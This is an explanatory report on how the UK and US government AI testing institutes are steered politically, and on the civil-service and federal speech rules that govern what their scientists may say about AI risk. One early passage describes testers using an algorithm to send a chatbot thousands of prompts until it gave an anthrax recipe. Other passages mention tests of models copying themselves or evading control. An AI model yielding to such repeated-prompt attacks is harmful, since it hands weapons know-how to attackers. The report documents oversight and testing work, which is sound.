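# Political control and civil-service neutrality at the UK and US government AI safety institutes

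## What the two institutes are and how a government can shape what they say

The United Kingdom and the United States each run a small government body that tests the most advanced AI systems, often before their developers release them to the public. Both governments set up these bodies in November 2023. Neither body can license a model or forbid its release. Developers give the testers access to their models under voluntary agreements, and the testers can report worrying results to the developer, ministers and officials, and sometimes the public.

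Much therefore depends on the wording of the institutes' public reports, which is hard to interpret. The testers work for elected governments, which choose what they study, appoint their managers and can withhold their papers. When an institute starts or stops mentioning a danger, an outsider cannot tell from the text alone whether its scientists have changed their minds.

### The UK institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Its staff study whether AI systems can help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical and biological weapons, and how well the safeguards on those systems hold. In one session, described in a New York Times article that The Indian Express ran in May 2026, four specialists asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send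 it thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe. The institute's listed research areas extend beyond present-day misuse to whether AI systems can copy themselves, manipulate people or evade attempts to control them. Those abilities are relevant to *loss of control*, a situation in which AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily regain control.

The UK institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, plus others in policy, operations and strategy. The Times put the total staff at roughly 100 and the government's funding at £360 million, which must be a total for several years. The highest pay below the senior leadership is about £145,000, and many of the staff turned down much larger offers from AI companies.

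The institute probably now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government, though sources differ. It began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Andy Burnham broke up after becoming prime minister in July 2026. In a fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*, the government moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office. Two days later, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) gave the destination more exactly as the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that joins the prime minister's staff at No 10 to the core of the Cabinet Office. In September, the Cabinet Office announced the institute's new vice-chair in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), with statements from the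 prime minister and the AI minister. The institute's website still listed it under DSIT in late November, but that text is most likely out of date. The announcements deserve more weight because the prime minister decides how to divide up departments.

No act of Parliament creates the institute or prescribes how to choose its director, so the government of the day and its senior officials make the choice. The founding director, Oliver Ilott, moved up to a post in DSIT in 2025. His successor, as interim director, was Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). By November 2026 the director was Henry de Zoete, a former AI adviser to the prime minister.

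### The US centre

The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards and does not regulate. Since 2025, the body's job has been to evaluate AI systems for national security risks, help companies write voluntary standards, and look for hidden vulnerabilities in foreign models. NIST records that the body evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026. Its scientists also examine unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. The Commerce Department says they should measure "demonstrable risks", and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples.

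The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (July 2026). The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts that at about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget and calls the centre "tiny", but gives no headcount. The centre has no *statutory footing*, meaning that no act of the legislature fixes its existence, duties and powers. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June 2026 would give it one, along with $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million.

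The Commerce Department formally appoints the director, but the White House strongly influences the choice. Collin Burns lost the job in April 2026 after the White House learned that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head. Raman is a *political appointee*, an official chosen by the government of the day who normally leaves when it does.

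### The sequence of names

Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed his institute on 14 February 2025 to stress security. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the American one on 3 June 2025 with a complaint about censorship and regulation. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* gives the date. The announcement date of the American institute's third name is less clear. In late September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* quotes the order at length. NIST last edited its general topic page on the technology, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September, and Reuters was using the institute's new name by 12 October.

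| Body | Name | In use from | Head of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Rishi Sunak |
| UK | AI Security Institute | 14 February 2025 | Keir Starmer |
| US | US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Joe Biden |
| US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | 3 June 2025 | Donald Trump |
| US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Between late September and 12 October 2026 | Donald Trump |

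### Belief, permitted speech and publication

Readers of the institutes' reports can easily confuse what a staff member believes, what that person may say, and what the institute publishes. Anna, a hypothetical employee of the UK institute, tests whether AI models can copy themselves. After two years, she thinks loss of control of AI is more likely than not within twenty years. She can hold that belief whatever her employer does, but the rules for civil servants determine whether she may repeat it to a journalist. Many people contribute to what the institute publishes, and her opinion may not appear in it at all.

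Published documents can also leave out opinion by design. When the UK institute issued its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a survey of two years of test results, DSIT wrote in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the report was "not intended to make policy recommendations". The lack of a call for regulation in it therefore doesn't show whether Anna wants regulation. Some findings never reach the public, since the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

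### Four means of influence

The bluntest way for a government to shape what a public body says is to set its *remit*, the list of subjects it tells the body to work on. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the release that accompanied the UK renaming, ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Human control stayed on the list, so Anna's tests go on. Kyle named it among the subjects his scientists were studying in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. Anna might have a harder time at the US centre. A model that copies itself in a laboratory is a demonstrable risk, but her forecast for the next twenty years is not, at least on a strict reading of the phrase. A manager could tell her to leave the forecast out without disputing it.

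A government can also influence an institute more slowly, through appointments and money. Suppose a new director from cyber defence moves four of Anna's six colleagues to cyber work. Nobody has contradicted Anna, but her team now finishes one paper a year instead of three. Small budgets have a similar effect because people who can do this testing are expensive to hire. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Congress in July 2026 that the US centre needed more resources to recruit them. Reorganisation can also drive staff away. After the break-up of DSIT, Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported a warning from Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's chair, that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random.

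*Clearance* is the approval staff must get before they publish or speak about their work. In her draft, Anna reports that a model completed seven of ten self-copying tasks, and judges that loss of control is likely. A reviewer keeps the result and removes the judgement. The reviewer's motive may be political, or it may equally be scientific, because ten laboratory tasks do not measure how likely anything is outside the laboratory. Readers cannot tell from the finished paper which it was.

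A government can also use its control over publication to make a warning public. On 29 November 2026 the institute's two directors wrote to Burnham about the risk that AI might outrun human control (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The prime minister asked the institute to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and it appeared the next day. The directors may well have written it with publication in mind, given how quickly it appeared, but the request to publish it came from the head of the government.

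Rules on personal speech also affect what staff say. UK civil servants have a duty of *impartiality*, which means they must serve governments of any party equally well and not act on personal political views. US agencies have *scientific integrity policies*, which protect research from political alteration and set out when scientists may speak about it. Both systems allow some *personal-capacity speech*, which is what an official says as a private person. A podcast invites Anna to talk. She could probably describe her published results, but probably could not add that ministers are acting too slowly. She is unsure exactly what the rules allow, so she declines. This is *self-censorship*, which means withholding a view, without being ordered to, for fear of the consequences.

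Anna's estimate has stayed the same throughout, and the public record of it is a figure of seven out of ten. The public could be just as unaware of a colleague who thinks loss of control is a remote possibility. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a passage from the directors' letter that includes the words "we believe, though remain highly uncertain". The letter has two signatures, and those words don't show how many of the institute's technical staff agree.

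### Why changed wording is weak evidence of changed belief

An institute's new wording is evidence of new beliefs among its scientists only to the extent that the wording would have been less likely if their beliefs had stayed the same. If a minister would have dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name whatever its scientists thought, an outsider can't learn anything about their views from the change. Most wording changes at the two institutes have at least one possible cause that doesn't depend on what the scientists believe.

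The simplest way for a government to shape what an institute says is to give it an order. Trump's September 2026 instruction on "Super Intelligence" covered the whole executive branch. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* pointed out that the instruction defined the term as the same technologies that federal law already covers as artificial intelligence. In June 2025, NIST (2025) described the centre's field as "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems". NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses the same phrase with "SI" in place of "AI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability, but the new wording does not show that the centre's staff think such a system exists.

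Self-censorship is harder to detect because it leaves no document. The two former officials who told the Associated Press about the US centre's dealings with the White House asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. This suggests that some people close to the centre see a risk in speaking, but it doesn't show what current staff would say if there were no risk.

Staff turnover can change an institution's language without changing anyone's mind, because different people are now writing. New evidence should change both wording and belief. The department's summary of the first *Trends Report* stated that the length of some cyber tasks that AI systems can complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament by the AI minister (Narayan, 2026), gave a doubling time of five months, based on tests that the institute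 published in May 2026. More urgent language after such a result needs no political explanation.

The remaining cause is a change in an institute's remit that leaves its staff's beliefs intact. If the UK institute has published little on bias since February 2025, the department's instruction explains that, whatever its staff think about bias. Outsiders can also disagree about whether a remit has changed. Investing News Network saw "a sharp ideological divergence" in the American renaming of 2025. MacKenzie saw the same core mission under a new name in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Stronger evidence about what staff believe would have to come from the staff themselves, for instance from what one named scientist said before a change and again after leaving the government.

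### Neutral competence and responsiveness

Scholars of public administration have long argued over how far a government should use such means. In a 1956 article, Herbert Kaufman used the name *neutral competence* for the ideal that officials do expert work by objective standards and not out of party loyalty. Hugh Heclo, writing in 1975, stressed that such officials still serve politicians: they give each new government their frank judgement, mostly in private, and then help it carry out its decisions. Terry Moe answered in 1985 that presidents have good reason to want *responsiveness* from the agencies, because voters hold them responsible for the performance of the whole government. Presidents get it by appointing loyal people and moving decisions into the White House. Both ideals have defenders in the current argument over the US centre. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American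 Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts", while others argued that officials closer to Trump might gain prominence and perhaps money. Kyle drew on both ideals in one passage of his Munich speech, when he said that the institute's staff were scientists and not politicians, and also said which subjects they would not cover.

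## What UK rules let civil servants say about risk

None of the main rules on what British civil servants may say mentions AI. A researcher at the UK institute who wants to talk publicly about the dangers of AI has to follow the same general rules as tax officials and diplomats. An act of Parliament lists four values, and the Civil Service Code spells out the duties that follow from them. A longer management code and several guidance documents cover particular settings, such as interviews, parliamentary hearings and election campaigns. Most of these texts leave a minister or manager to decide hard cases.

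### The Civil Service Code

Section 7 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* requires the government to hold civil servants to integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality, whichever party is in power. Special advisers, the political aides ministers personally choose, need not be objective or impartial.

The UK government's *Civil Service code* defines four values. Integrity means putting public service above one's own interests, and honesty means being truthful and open. Objectivity means basing advice and decisions on rigorous analysis of the evidence. Impartiality includes acting solely on the merits of the case. The Code is part of each civil servant's contract.

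Several duties in the Civil Service Code restrict what civil servants can say. They need a minister's authorisation for any contact with the media. Physics Today's *New UK policy regarding the media raises concerns for scientists* (2015) reported protests from science writers and press officers against this rule, which the government added in March 2015. Civil servants also must not disclose official information without authority, even after they leave the civil service.

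Civil servants must keep the confidence of ministers while making sure that they could have the same relationship with a future government. This goes further than a ban on party campaigning. Suppose Anna, the hypothetical researcher who tests whether models can copy themselves, says in public that the previous government ignored the danger. Her current minister may be pleased, but if the previous governing party returns to office, its ministers will have a reason to distrust her advice.

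Under the same Code, officials must base their advice on the evidence and must not ignore "inconvenient facts" or knowingly mislead ministers or Parliament. If Anna's minister were about to tell MPs that no AI model can copy itself, and Anna had just watched one complete seven of ten self-copying tasks, she would have to report that result through her managers. She would do so in private, so outsiders would see the minister's policy but not her warning. Once the minister had decided on that policy, Anna could not obstruct it by refusing to carry it out.

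The duty of honesty also limits what a manager can order. A manager can tell Anna to leave her forecast out of a paper, but cannot properly tell her to write that loss of control is unlikely if she believes the opposite. *Chapter 3 Political Impartiality*, from an unofficial handbook for civil servants, likewise advises them never to write or say anything they know or suspect to be untrue. An institute's silence about a risk is therefore weaker evidence of what its staff think than a flat denial would be, because under these rules a manager can order silence more easily than a false statement.

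An official who thinks an instruction breaches the Code can go to a line manager, then to an officer the department has nominated to advise on the Code, and then to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment. The Commission does not treat disagreements about the merits of policy or about management decisions as matters for the Code. Anna could complain about an order to falsify a result but not about a decision to end her project. If the procedures do not resolve her complaint and she cannot carry out her instructions, she has to resign.

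### Publications, interviews and political activity

The Civil Service Management Code has more detailed rules. The government's published text, *CSMC April 2015* (2015), requires civil servants to clear in advance any publication, broadcast or public discussion that draws on official information or experience. Anna learned most of what she knows about self-copying models at work, so almost any talk she gives on the subject draws on official experience and needs approval. Her department decides on publications. The minister decides on media contact, unless the department has agreed a dispensation, which can cover a whole block of posts or area of work.

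Civil servants must not take part in their official capacity, even anonymously, in surveys about their attitudes or opinions on political matters or policy. This limits what surveys can reveal about the beliefs of the institute's staff. A pollster could probably ask them when a model will pass a certain technical test, but not whether governments should slow AI development. A question about the likelihood of loss of control falls between these, and a cautious manager would probably not let staff answer it.

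The management code counts more than party work as political activity. It includes speaking in public on "matters of national political controversy", and expressing views on them in articles, books or letters to the press. How far a civil servant may do these things depends on the post:

- Members of the senior civil service, and staff at the levels immediately below it, may not take part in national political activity at all.
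- Staff in industrial and non-office grades may take part freely.
- Everyone else needs permission. Departments should normally give it unless the post is sensitive, for example because its holder advises ministers on policy, regularly speaks for the government to companies, or represents it abroad.

A department that refuses permission must explain why, and the civil servant can appeal. Office staff must in any case avoid all comment on controversies that affect their own ministers' responsibilities. Elected trade union representatives can speak more freely, but only to represent their members' legitimate interests, and they must make clear that they speak for the union.

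These rules are old but current. The government's *Civil Service management code* (2013) page lists only one update since the November 2016 edition, a change to the summary text in January 2026.

### Parliament, social media and elections

The UK government's *2014 Osmotherly Rules* (2014) is the guidance for civil servants, including government scientists, who give evidence to select committees, the groups of MPs or peers who question departments about their work. Civil servants appear as representatives of their ministers. They may explain a policy and the reasons for it in full, but may not offer personal views on it. Ministers have the final say on which official appears, as the journalist Richard Vize reported for Civil Service World, so they can send someone else. Parliament has never endorsed the rules, so MPs can ask for an opinion that the witness has to withhold. The ban on personal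 views applies to government policy, so it doesn't prevent officials from reporting test results, and it might not prevent them from giving a scientific estimate.

The Cabinet Office's *Social media guidance for civil servants* (2014) applies the same standards to civil servants at work and in a personal capacity. They may post in their own time, but they need authorisation to comment on government policies and should avoid politically controversial issues completely. Breaking these rules can lead to dismissal. Nobody has drawn up a list of controversial issues, and the guidance advises, "If in doubt, don't post it."

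Further restrictions apply in the weeks before an election, a period often called *purdah*. Jeremy Heywood wrote in *Cabinet Secretary letter to Science Media Centre* (2017) that they are meant to protect the civil service's impartiality, ensure that official resources are used properly and avoid competition with the candidates. Routine work continues. Under the UK government's *General Election Guidance 2019* (2019), for instance, the heads of executive agencies still answer enquiries about day-to-day management but take special care to avoid political controversy. The Cabinet Office writes the guidance and each department applies it.

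Scientists have long disputed how much of this should apply to them. Sarah Main, then director of the Campaign for Science and Engineering, argued in 2017 that scientists on the public payroll could still give expert comment during a campaign, because it was essential business and not politically controversial. The Science Media Centre, a charity that connects scientists with journalists, complained of "mission creep" in its reminder *pre election period* (2024), because institutions had told even university scientists that they could not speak to the media. If AI regulation were a central issue in an election campaign, the UK institute would probably hold back a report on extreme risk until after the vote, whatever its findings.

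### Restrictions on public speaking since 2025

In June 2025, the No 10 communications team went beyond the published rules. Its internal guidance banned officials from speaking at events with audience questions or where organisers expected journalists, according to White and Thomas in *The government should not ban public servants from speaking in public*. Their think tank, the Institute for Government, had to cancel an event on public spending when a Treasury official withdrew. Organisers of a land warfare conference told journalists that they could not report an air chief marshal's speech, according to Civil Service World's *‘Unworkable’: Former senior civil servants question new public speaking rules*.

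The argument for some such rule is that voters can remove ministers but not officials, so ministers should be the government's main spokespeople. White and Thomas accepted this but objected to making ministers the only spokespeople, partly because officials often know the technical detail better, and partly because White and Thomas saw little sign that officials had been speaking inappropriately at public events.

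Scientists got an exemption, though its limits are unclear. According to the Civil Service World opinion article *Restricting civil servants damages good government*, even expert media briefings by senior officials at first needed a clear justification and political supervision. Chris Wormald, the cabinet secretary, then confirmed that "scientific and medical experts" could continue their public and media engagements. *Think tank welcomes 'relaxation' of rules on civil servants speaking in public* (Markson, 2025) quotes a letter from White welcoming the confirmation. A machine-learning researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities would count as a scientific expert on any ordinary reading. But the exemption lifts only the extra ban of 2025, and the older duty to clear material in advance remains.

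Nobody outside government can check the exact wording of the guidance. The Cabinet Office minister Gould (2025), in *Civil Servants*, told Parliament that ministers had no plans to publish it and approved public activity case by case. After the government amended the guidance, Chaytor (2025), in *Good policymaking requires open dialogue*, still relayed anecdotal reports of officials seeking extra approvals before attending discussions with academics. In October 2025 Gould's colleague Nick Thomas-Symonds told the think tank that officials could take part in events with outside groups, but might need further approval if the media were likely to attend. In March 2026 Thomas-Symonds (2026), in *Civil Servants*, described updated guidance as "a live policy area". He gave no completion date, and in April he referred a questioner back to that answer.

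### Whom the rules cover at the institute

Independent scientific advisers have far more freedom than civil servants. Advisers such as a university professor who sits on a government advisory committee are covered by the Principles of Scientific Advice to Government, which the government issued in 2010 after dismissing its drugs adviser David Nutt. The Principles allow advisers to publish their research and disagree publicly with government policy if they respect confidentiality and make clear in what capacity they are speaking. They do not cover civil servants, including those whose job is to give scientific advice.

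Most of the institute's researchers are civil servants, though many were hired without the fair and open competition by which the Code says civil servants are appointed. Companies compete hard for AI specialists and often take a candidate from application to first day in a week, so the Civil Service Commission let the institute skip open competition for certain types of role, after technical and behavioural interviews, as described in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). This exception does not change what researchers may say once hired. DSIT's *Appointments by exception since 4 July 2024* counts the institute's technical staff among the civil servants appointed this way, and the AI Security Institute's recruitment advert, *Expression of Interest*, directs applicants to the Code.

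Many of these appointments are temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists fifteen people at the institute, including its head of alignment, all on 24-month terms. A short contract could make a researcher more cautious if she hopes for a renewal, or less cautious if she could easily get a job at an AI company.

The ban on taking part in national politics depends on grade, so it does not necessarily cover someone with high pay. At the top level in the institute's advert, nearly half of the £145,000 is a technical allowance. The director's post is sensitive on almost any reading, because its duties in an AI Security Institute advert of June 2026 include turning technical findings into government action and leading work with the national security community.

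Secondees, who work at the institute while still employed by another organisation, very probably also come under the Code during their posting. The Commission records secondments as a kind of exceptional appointment to the civil service, and DSIT mentions secondees when it explains its figures for such appointments. After the posting, a secondee from a university could comment as freely as she could before it, but would still have to keep official information confidential.

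It is less clear which rules apply to Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair. A chair who is an office-holder rather than an employee need not be a civil servant, in which case his terms of appointment determine what he may say. His public warning about random reorganisations suggests that he can speak more freely than the staff, since an ordinary official would have needed clearance to make it. Outside fellows who keep their university posts are probably closer to independent advisers, whose main duty to the institute is to protect the confidential material it shows them. The contract for either role could set stricter terms.

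### Four things a researcher might do

Suppose Anna is a direct employee below the senior grades and her team briefs ministers. Her department is now probably the Cabinet Office, which also writes much of the guidance she has to follow.

Anna first wants to publish the result that a model completed seven of ten self-copying tasks. The rules allow this with clearance, and the institute's job advert offers recruits "opportunities to publish". If she sends the paper to a learned journal, she doesn't need the separate approval from the head of the department that a deal with a private publisher would require. Her manager must still judge whether the details would help an attacker or expose a company's secrets, and can delay or refuse publication on such grounds. Nobody may change the number of tasks reported as completed. If her manager refuses publication, Anna cannot give the paper to a journalist.

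A podcast host then asks Anna for her personal probability of catastrophe, which she puts at 20%. She can tell ministers this in private, and if they ask her how serious the danger is, she should give them her honest view and the evidence for it. No rule expressly forbids her to say it in public, but she needs approval because her figure draws on official experience, and a podcast may also count as media contact. It is harder to judge whether the number is a scientific statement or a political one. A manager might approve "20%, with great uncertainty" in a technical talk but refuse the same words in the week of a parliamentary vote on AI. The decision also depends on what ministers want the public to hear. The prime minister requested the directors' letter of November 2026 but has made no such request of Anna, so her manager may well refuse to let her give a number that the directors could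 give freely.

Next, a friend sends Anna an open letter that calls on governments to pause the development of more powerful AI. Signing it would mean taking a public position on a pause, which is very likely a matter of national political controversy, so she needs permission. Her department can refuse because her team advises ministers. A colleague in a senior grade could not sign at all. Leaving out her job title would help little, because the duty to appear impartial also applies in her private life. Ministers' support for a pause would not be enough either, because a later government might oppose one and would still need to trust her. The rules leave a manager some discretion, but most managers would probably say no.

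Finally, Anna wants to write that the government has been wrong not to legislate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that only legislation could let the institute make companies share their models. Anna could state that fact in a talk that her department has cleared, because it only describes the law. She could not add that ministers have failed in their duty. They are her own ministers and the matter is controversial, so the management code requires her to avoid comment, and her manager has almost no discretion. If a select committee asked for her opinion, she would have to explain the government's position instead. The Civil Service Commission would not take up her complaint, because it concerns the merits of a policy. She can put the case for a law to ministers as strongly as the evidence allows. If they reject it, she can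 carry out their decision or resign. Once she has left, she can publish her criticism, as long as she discloses no official information.

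## What US rules let federal scientists say about risk

The First Amendment's protection of free speech applies to the US government as an employer, so federal scientists can invoke it against their own agencies, but only for some of what they say. Statutes also govern employees' party political activity and whistleblowing, and Commerce Department orders specify what staff at the US centre must clear before they speak.

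### Speaking as a citizen and speaking as an employee

An Illinois school board dismissed a teacher, Marvin Pickering, after he wrote to a local newspaper criticising how the board raised and spent money. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled the dismissal unconstitutional. It weighed Pickering's interest as a citizen in commenting on matters of public concern against the board's interest as an employer in running its schools efficiently. His letter contained errors, but nobody had shown that he made them knowingly or recklessly, and it had not disrupted the schools. Courts still use this balancing test when a public employer punishes someone for speaking.

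The government faces a harder test when it restricts a whole class of employees in advance. Congress once banned federal employees from taking fees for speeches and articles, even on subjects unconnected with their jobs. The employees who sued included a postal worker who lectured on the Quaker religion and a government microbiologist who reviewed dance performances. In *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down the ban for all but the most senior staff, because the government had not shown that the harm to its operations outweighed the interests of so many speakers and their potential audiences. A rule forbidding every NIST scientist to discuss AI risk in private life would face the same test and probably fail.

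*Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) removed a large amount of speech from this balance. Richard Ceballos, a Los Angeles prosecutor, wrote a memo to his supervisors arguing that a sheriff's deputy had misrepresented facts to get a search warrant. He claimed that his office retaliated by reassigning him and denying him a promotion. The Court held, five to four, that employees who speak as part of their official duties do not speak as citizens, so the First Amendment does not protect them from discipline for it. The majority reasoned that employers must be able to control work they have commissioned, and that whistleblower laws already help people who expose wrongdoing. Justice Stevens objected that the decision gave employees a reason to go public before talking to their superiors.

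Ben, a hypothetical evaluator at the US centre, runs the same self-copying tests as Anna and gets the same result, seven out of ten. If he writes an internal memo arguing that the model is too dangerous to release, he is in Ceballos's position. The centre could move him to other work because of the memo, and the Constitution would not protect him.

Suppose Ben instead writes a newspaper article at home on a Saturday, forecasting that loss of control is more likely than not within twenty years. The article is very probably citizen speech, even though he learned the subject at work. In *Lane v. Franks* (2014), the Court held that the test is whether the speech itself is ordinarily part of the job, not whether it merely concerns the job. A court would then weigh Ben's interest in speaking against the centre's interests. The centre could argue that companies will stop voluntarily sharing unreleased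 models if its testers alarm the public. That argument is weak against a general forecast but strong against an article attacking a developer whose model Ben is testing that week. It would also be stronger if the centre's director had written the article, because courts expect more restraint from people in policymaking or public roles.

Conference talks are harder to classify. NIST's May 2026 vacancy notice, *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations*, lists representing the centre's team at meetings with industry and academia as one of the duties. If Ben has a similar duty, a talk to an industry audience is probably job speech, even at a weekend. The *Garcetti* majority warned that employers cannot restrict employees' rights by writing excessively broad job descriptions, but a duty to represent the team is quite specific.

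### Party politics

The Hatch Act, which Congress passed in 1939 and relaxed in 1993, restricts partisan activity, meaning activity aimed at the success or failure of a party, a partisan group or a candidate for partisan office. Federal employees may not do this on duty or in a federal building, and may not use their official authority to affect an election. They also may not run for partisan office or, in general, ask for political donations. Most can campaign for a candidate in their own time, but career members of the Senior Executive Service, the top grade of managers, and staff of certain security agencies may not take an active part in campaigns.

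The Act does not restrict speech just because the issue is controversial. Ben can argue at home for a pause in AI development without breaking the Act, but he probably breaks it if he posts from his office that voters should reject a senator for opposing a pause.

### What Commerce staff must clear

The Department of Commerce's *Public Communications* (2008) sorts employees' public statements into categories, each with its own approval procedure. An employee's immediate supervisor decides which category a statement belongs to. The policy was still in force when the department revised its scientific integrity order in August 2026.

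| What Ben wants to say | Category | Clearance |
|---|---|---|
| His test results, in a paper or an interview | Fundamental research communication | The head of NIST, or someone they designate, approves written and audiovisual material |
| What the centre plans to do about those results | Official communication | The head of NIST or a designee approves; for the media, public affairs staff must approve too |
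| His own opinion of AI risk, in his own time | Non-official communication of interest | He gives notice and submits any written material for a review of at most 14 days |
| His opinion of the local schools, in his own time | Other non-official communication | None |

Research communications have unusual protection. Whoever approves Ben's paper may not consider its implications for policy, budgets or management. Ben may discuss his research with journalists without going through the public affairs office, though he must follow NIST's internal procedures. If readers might mistake one of his conclusions for the department's view, he must make clear that it is his own. Under the order, a manager may cut his twenty-year forecast for scientific reasons, but not because the White House would dislike it. Ben can appeal in writing to NIST's senior career employee, who should rule within two business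 days.

This protection ends once a paper touches on policy. If Ben recommended that companies delay releasing such models, the whole paper would probably become an official communication, and only designated spokespeople may speak officially on policy. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that supports government scientists, complained that the order made only a limited exception for science (PEER, 2010). It made similar complaints about Democratic administrations. PEER's *OSTP Slips Gag Rule into Model Scientific Integrity Policy* (2023) criticized a model policy from President Biden's White House that barred scientists from making statements without permission if anyone could construe them as judgments of federal policy. PEER's *Gag Provisions Embedded in Federal Scientific Integrity Policies* (2024) quotes a similar clause from the Department of Agriculture's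 policy.

Ben has more freedom when he speaks for himself. Reviewers of his Saturday article may look only for restricted material, breaches of ethics rules, and passages that attribute his personal views to the department. They may not block an opinion because they disagree with it. He must add a disclaimer if readers could mistake the article for an official view, and he may not use office time or equipment. If a podcast host calls unexpectedly, he can speak first and notify NIST afterwards.

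Secrecy rules apply in every category. NIST's vacancy notice requires a clearance for highly classified intelligence, and people with that access sign agreements to submit related writing for security review, even after they leave. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential information without legal authority. The centre often tests unreleased models, so the Act could cover much of what Ben knows.

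### Whistleblowing and the censorship of research

Whistleblower law protects some disclosures that an agency has refused to clear. Managers may not punish employees for revealing what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, gross mismanagement, an abuse of authority, or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Employees can tell the press unless a statute specifically prohibits the disclosure or the information is classified. In those cases, they can tell an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, an agency that investigates retaliation against federal employees.

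The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 extended this protection to employees who report the censorship of research, which it defines as any effort to distort, misrepresent or suppress research, analysis or technical information. The employee must also reasonably believe that the censorship violates the law or causes another serious harm on the list. If a manager changed Ben's seven out of ten to zero in a report that others would use to judge whether a model was safe, Ben would have a good claim. His claim would be weak if the manager only removed his forecast, because an honest dispute over evidence is not censorship. A complaint that the president regulates AI too little would normally fall outside the Act, since it concerns a lawful policy choice.

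Employees may also write to Congress. The Lloyd-LaFollette Act of 1912 protects their right to give information to either house or its members, and Commerce's public communications order does not apply to material for Congress. Ben could send his forecast to the House science committee as a private citizen, though he could not send classified material through ordinary channels.

### The "gold standard science" order

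President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, on 23 May 2025. It set nine standards for federal research, including that research be reproducible, open about error and uncertainty, and subject to unbiased peer review. The order also required each agency to return to the scientific integrity policy it had on 19 January 2021 until it issued a new one, according to the Department of the Interior's *2024 National Tribal Consultation DOI Scientific Integrity Policy*.

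For NIST, that meant *Scientific Integrity* (2019), which covered federal employees and associates doing scientific work. NIST's *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024) had explicitly added political appointees. SPARC (2025), a group that campaigns for open research, reported in September that NIST was writing the nine standards into its integrity programme.

The Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026) replaced the department's earlier policy, effective 19 August 2026. The order lists political appointees among the people it covers. It forbids fabrication, plagiarism and falsification, and it counts leaving out results as falsification if that makes the record inaccurate. It defines scientific integrity in terms of honesty, objectivity and transparency, but has no separate ban on political interference, the issue in the 2019 dispute over a hurricane forecast. The 2008 order still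 governs when scientists may speak.

NIST can keep investigating complaints under its own procedures if those procedures do not conflict with Trump's order. It must report on the complaints twice a year to Commerce's scientific integrity officer. The commerce secretary chooses that officer, who reports to the deputy secretary, a political appointee. Staff brought five cases to NIST's own integrity officer in 2024 (NIST, 2024).

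Where a Commerce agency has no complaint procedure, the department's officer handles the complaint. The officer has 14 days to decide whether to investigate, and then picks a committee of five employees, three of them experts in the subject. The committee has 120 days to investigate and 30 more to report, and the officer then makes the final decision within seven days. Complaints about people who work directly under the secretary or deputy secretary go to the inspector general instead. This partly addresses the worry that political appointees would judge themselves, but it would not help Ben if his complaint were about the director of NIST.

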